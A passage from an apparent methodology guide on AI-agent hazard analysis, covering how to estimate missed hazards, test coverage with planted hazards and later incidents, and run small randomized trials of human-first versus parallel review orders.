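For hazards too, the best use of an estimate is probably to justify another session. If a team estimates that 40 hazards are missing, it has good reason to hold one, and it loses only an afternoon if the estimate is wrong. A low estimate, such as 3, is a poor reason to stop, because blind lists that share the same obvious hazards would produce it even if many others were missing. The estimates also don't measure how severe the missing hazards are.

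### Planted hazards and later incidents

Planted hazards provide a check that doesn't depend on overlap. Before the study, a non-participant adds ten dangerous features to the agent's description, such as permission to delete backups. If the finished list covers seven of them, the estimated detection rate is 70%. With only ten planted hazards, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.

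The result probably makes the team's list look more complete than it is, because whoever planted the hazards had to think of them first, so they tend to be the kind that people think of. It's still useful to compare how many planted hazards the analysts and the AI each found. A list that misses most of them clearly needs more work. The organiser has to remove the fake features afterwards, along with any safeguards that the team designed for them.

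Later incidents test the list because nobody selects the hazards they involve. After each incident or near miss, someone checks whether the hazard was on the list before release. If it was missing, the team can look for the reason in the records. They may find that nobody thought of it, that the AI listed it and an analyst rejected it, or that a bad merge absorbed it into another entry. Each cause calls for a different change to the procedure, and the team needs the records to tell them apart.

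The share of incidents that were on the list is a biased measure of coverage. Hazards that the team listed and fixed cause no incidents, so the incidents that do happen come disproportionately from hazards the team missed. Rare disasters may not happen during the years when incidents are counted. Including incidents at other companies with similar agents provides more cases sooner, but only those that became public after both the study and the end of the model's training can be used.

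### A small trial of the orders

A company that reviews many systems can also test the orders on its own teams. It draws lots to decide which teams work human-first and which work in parallel on the first system, and the teams switch orders for the second. A team can't review the same system twice because it would remember its first list. Every team gets the same description, model, prompts and total working time, including time spent checking AI entries.

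Afterwards, the company merges all the teams' lists for a system into one reference list. Two people who don't know which order each team used decide which entries are real and which are severe. The company should choose its main measure before it starts. For hazards, a sensible one is the share of severe entries on each team's joint list. The company should also count the hazards that people found and the AI missed, because reading the AI's list first is likely to do the most damage there.

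A study with few teams can detect only large differences between the orders. If the number of hazards that teams find in the same system has a standard deviation of 8, a study with ten teams on each order has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 hazards and would usually miss a difference of 5. Having every team try both orders helps, because a strong team then raises the results for both orders.

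A company with only four analysts can run a slower version. For each new system, it randomly picks two analysts to read the AI's list before writing their own, and it compares how many hazards each analyst adds that the AI missed. After ten systems, it has 20 lists from each order. The two analysts who write without seeing the AI's list still protect the study from missing hazards that would be lost if everyone read it first. Only their lists and the AI's should go into the estimate of what is missing.
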